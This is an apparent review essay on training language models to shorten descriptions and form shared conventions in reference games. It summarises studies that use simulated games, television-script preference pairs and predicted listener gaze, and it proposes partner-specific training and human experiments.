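The abstract gives 15% for photographs, as does the abstract of the version published in July 2026, but the introduction gives 16%. The paper has no table of success rates to show which figure is correct. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

People would have become faster anyway as they got used to the pictures, so the comparison between speakers is more informative. On the last repetition, the same people responded significantly faster to the trained speaker than to the comparison models. Some of that advantage must come from its descriptions being shorter and so quicker to read, which helps the listener but isn't separate evidence that a convention had formed. Better evidence of a convention is that the trained speaker introduced few new words from one description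 to the next. In ratings, people preferred the trained speaker to the untrained model for tangrams but had no clear preference for photographs.

To find out whether training needs to target both success and brevity, Vaduguru and colleagues removed each goal in turn. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate with people than the full version, but its descriptions were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. They used model listeners to test a speaker trained only for brevity, and the listeners' accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance. The full method worked less well on another model, Pixtral-12B, whose descriptions shortened by only about 13% with a model listener.

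These results are much better than those Jones and colleagues got when they paired people with GPT-5. Training for brevity can't be the whole explanation, because prompting GPT-5 to be brief improved accuracy only slightly. The game with four pictures was also easier than the one with ten, and the speaker had learned from human descriptions of tangrams. If people and models struggle because they see the figures differently, learning from those descriptions may have mattered as much as the simulated games. Running the games with and without that training would show how much it mattered, though the experimenter would need another way to get usable descriptions from the untrained model.

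Vaduguru and colleagues also warn against rewarding brevity alone outside games. A model recommending a product could persuade someone in few words by leaving out something important.

### Learning from television scripts

People shorten their descriptions in ordinary conversation, and a model can learn from those examples without playing any games. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, by Hua, Wang and Artzi, took its examples from 2,000 television scripts. A program found places where characters mentioned the same thing more than once. In an episode of the comedy *Frasier*, for instance, the title character first says "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later "the parade".

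From these places the researchers built two kinds of preference pair:

- At a later mention, the short phrase from the script is preferred to the full one. There were 11,106 of these pairs.
- At the first mention, the full phrase is preferred to the short one. There were 10,135 of these.

Without the second kind, a model might just learn to be terse, and say "the parade" to someone who had never heard of it. Hua, Wang and Artzi also taught the model to write a special marker before every repeated mention, so that it would decide whether something was new before choosing words for it. The model first learned where to put the marker, with a penalty for changing anything else about its writing, and then trained on the preference pairs.

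The trained models played a text-only reference game with everyday items, such as a dustpan and a laundry basket, as targets. The speaker had to describe each item without naming it. Over six repetitions, Gemma-2-9b shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama-3.1-8b by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Gemma first described a bowl by comparing it with the plates and the pot, and ended with "the round thing". Accuracy rose as the messages became shorter. Before training, neither model became more efficient, and off-the-shelf models often wrote longer messages as the game went on.

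People still did considerably better, ending at 17.3 characters. But this figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, who Hua, Wang and Artzi think had misunderstood the instructions. In Vaduguru and colleagues' study, 9 of 30 human speakers describing photographs and 6 of 12 describing tangrams also kept varying their wording. A designer aiming for a "human-like" model should therefore say which people it is supposed to resemble.

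The most encouraging result is that the habit of shortening descriptions carried over to a different task, completing answers in conversations about public services such as social security and vehicle registration. Of 481 cases, the trained Llama referred back to something more briefly than the original Llama in 135 and less briefly in 46, and most of the rest were ties. Scores on a test of general ability barely changed.

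This method trains the model without a listener. The model learns how people's phrases usually shorten, but nothing in its training depends on whether anyone understood them. Hua, Wang and Artzi acknowledge that their models don't account for the effort or usefulness of a message. They also tested the trained models only with GPT-4o-mini as the listener, although human speakers had got similar results with GPT-4o and with human listeners.

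### Learning from where people look

In both methods so far, the training signal arrives only once a description is complete. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, used a signal for each word. They trained a model on 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements as they listened to descriptions of objects in photographs. Given a new description, this model predicts where a person would be looking after each word. One of the rewards they tried for the speaker was

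reward for a word = (distance from target before the word − distance after it) ÷ distance at the start

Suppose a listener's gaze starts 100 pixels from a man in a pink shirt. It moves to 60 pixels away when the speaker says "man" and reaches him at "pink". "Man" earns 0.4 and "pink" earns 0.6. If the speaker then adds that the man has short brown hair and is looking left, those words earn nothing.

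Wright and Suhr compared this with training on an ordinary model listener, which points at a place in the picture. Each row below shows results with human listeners:

| Speaker | Correct | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, reward for each word | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze, reward if the gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
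| Ordinary listener, reward for success | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary listener, reward only up to the first hit | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The drop to 4.0 words and the rise to 80.0% reported in the abstract come from different speakers. The briefest gaze-trained speaker was about as accurate as the untrained one, which is still impressive given that it used roughly a quarter of the words.

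The two-word speaker shows that tests with machine listeners can miss a speaker's failure with people. When the listener was Qwen2.5-VL, this speaker did slightly better than the untrained one, with 46.2% against 45.7%, but with people it did more than eight points worse. Qwen had played no part in the training, so a code shared only by the two training models can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is that some short phrases are enough for models in general but not for people. Wright and Suhr also point out that their ordinary listener understands coordinates, which would describe a position efficiently to a machine but be useless to a person.

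They didn't study repeated games, so their speakers had no earlier rounds to draw on. The method could make a model's first description easier for a person to follow, but it wouldn't produce a convention between the two.

### What the experiments leave open

A speaker trained with a model listener may learn that listener's private associations. The human results of Vaduguru and colleagues show that any such associations did not prevent understanding, but not how much better the speaker might have done if trained with another listener. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) points out that a speaker with a single listener can overfit its words to that partner, and recommends using several listeners.

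No one has tested whether these models adopt a person's own terms. Jones and colleagues observe that the model was always the speaker in the simulated-game study. People could only respond by clicking on a picture, so they could not propose names. A model that learns to shorten its own descriptions might still ignore the names its partner suggests.

The third gap is in handling a change of partner. Every simulated game began with an empty record, so the trained speaker started again with longer descriptions. But an assistant in an office may keep records of conversations with many people. If it has settled on "the dancer" with Anna and then talks to Ben, the phrase is already in its record although Ben has never heard it. The television pairs teach a model to notice whether something has come up before, but not whether the current listener was there.

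### Training for a particular partner

The simulated games could be extended to cover all three gaps. The speaker would play with many listener models from different developers, and some of them would stay out of training for later tests. Each session would include a change of partner:

1. The speaker plays several blocks with listener A, and the two take turns describing.
2. Listener B, who has seen none of this, replaces A for a block. The record of A's games stays available to the speaker, labelled with A's name.
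3. A returns for a final block.

Each listener would see only the games it had played. A short name from A's games would often fail with B, so preferring the shortest successful description should itself teach the speaker to use longer descriptions with B and return to the short names with A. The trainer could also add explicit preference pairs for these switches. For a picture that only A knew by its short name, the trainer would prefer the full description when B was listening and the short name when A was listening.

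Several listeners with identical histories could judge each description, so that one lucky guess doesn't reward an obscure name. Suppose a description succeeds only if at least four out of five listeners choose correctly, and that they guess independently. A one-word name that works 40% of the time would pass in about 9% of cases, compared with 40% with one listener. An established name that works 95% of the time would pass in about 98%. Real models' errors are not independent, so a panel of different models would be better than five copies of one model.

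To teach the speaker to adopt its partner's terms, the trainer could create preference pairs in which the partner, A, has called a figure "the swan" and the speaker has called it "the dancer". If both names work, the preferred response would use "the swan". If A's name would also fit another picture on the screen, the preferred response would use a description that distinguishes the two pictures. Two studies suggest that such training is feasible. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses preference pairs to train models to answer in the user's variety of a language, and *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trains simple agents to imitate their partner's word choices as well as to succeed at their task.

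The speaker also needs a record of the terms it has used with each partner. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a machine matcher that keeps settled, pending and rejected terms separate. A list like this for each partner would let a model distinguish names the partner has accepted from names the model has only tried.

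### Testing it with people

Before any human study, the experimenter can run an inexpensive test by giving the model the same transcript twice and changing only the name of the person who took part. If Anna took part and is now listening, the model should use the short label "the dancer". If Ben took part instead and Anna is new, it should give a fuller description. A model that writes the same thing both times is responding only to the text, regardless of its partner.

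To find out whether the speaker has learned machine associations, the experimenter should have both the trained and the untrained speaker play with held-out models and with people, and compare

(improvement with models) − (improvement with people)

For Wright and Suhr's two-word speaker, this difference is 0.5 − (−8.4), or about 9 points. A large positive difference means that training taught the speaker something that helps machines more than people. Repeating the calculation with the listener used in training would show how much of the difference is specific to that listener.

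The main study would follow the training sessions, but with two people in place of A and B and tangrams that the model has never seen. Before the game, half of the people in A's role would learn to call one ambiguous figure "the swan", and the other half "the teapot". If the model later says "swan" in 60% of its descriptions to the first group and 5% of those to the second, the 55-point difference comes from the partner. This comparison is necessary because the model might say "swan" without any prompting.

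Partner B should have had as much practice with the same figures as partner A, but with somebody else. The model's first description of each figure to B matters most, because B's mistakes can't yet have prompted it to explain more. When A comes back, the model should immediately resume using the short names it used with A. If it doesn't, it has probably discarded A's conventions instead of setting them aside.

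All participants should receive the same information about their partner. *A model of rational interlocutors* reviews experiments in which people adopted more of their partner's wording when they believed it was a computer, and one spoken experiment in which they adopted less of its sentence structure. Two comparison groups would make the results easier to interpret: pairs of people, and people paired with the untrained model prompted to be brief. The second group would show whether training did more than shorten messages.
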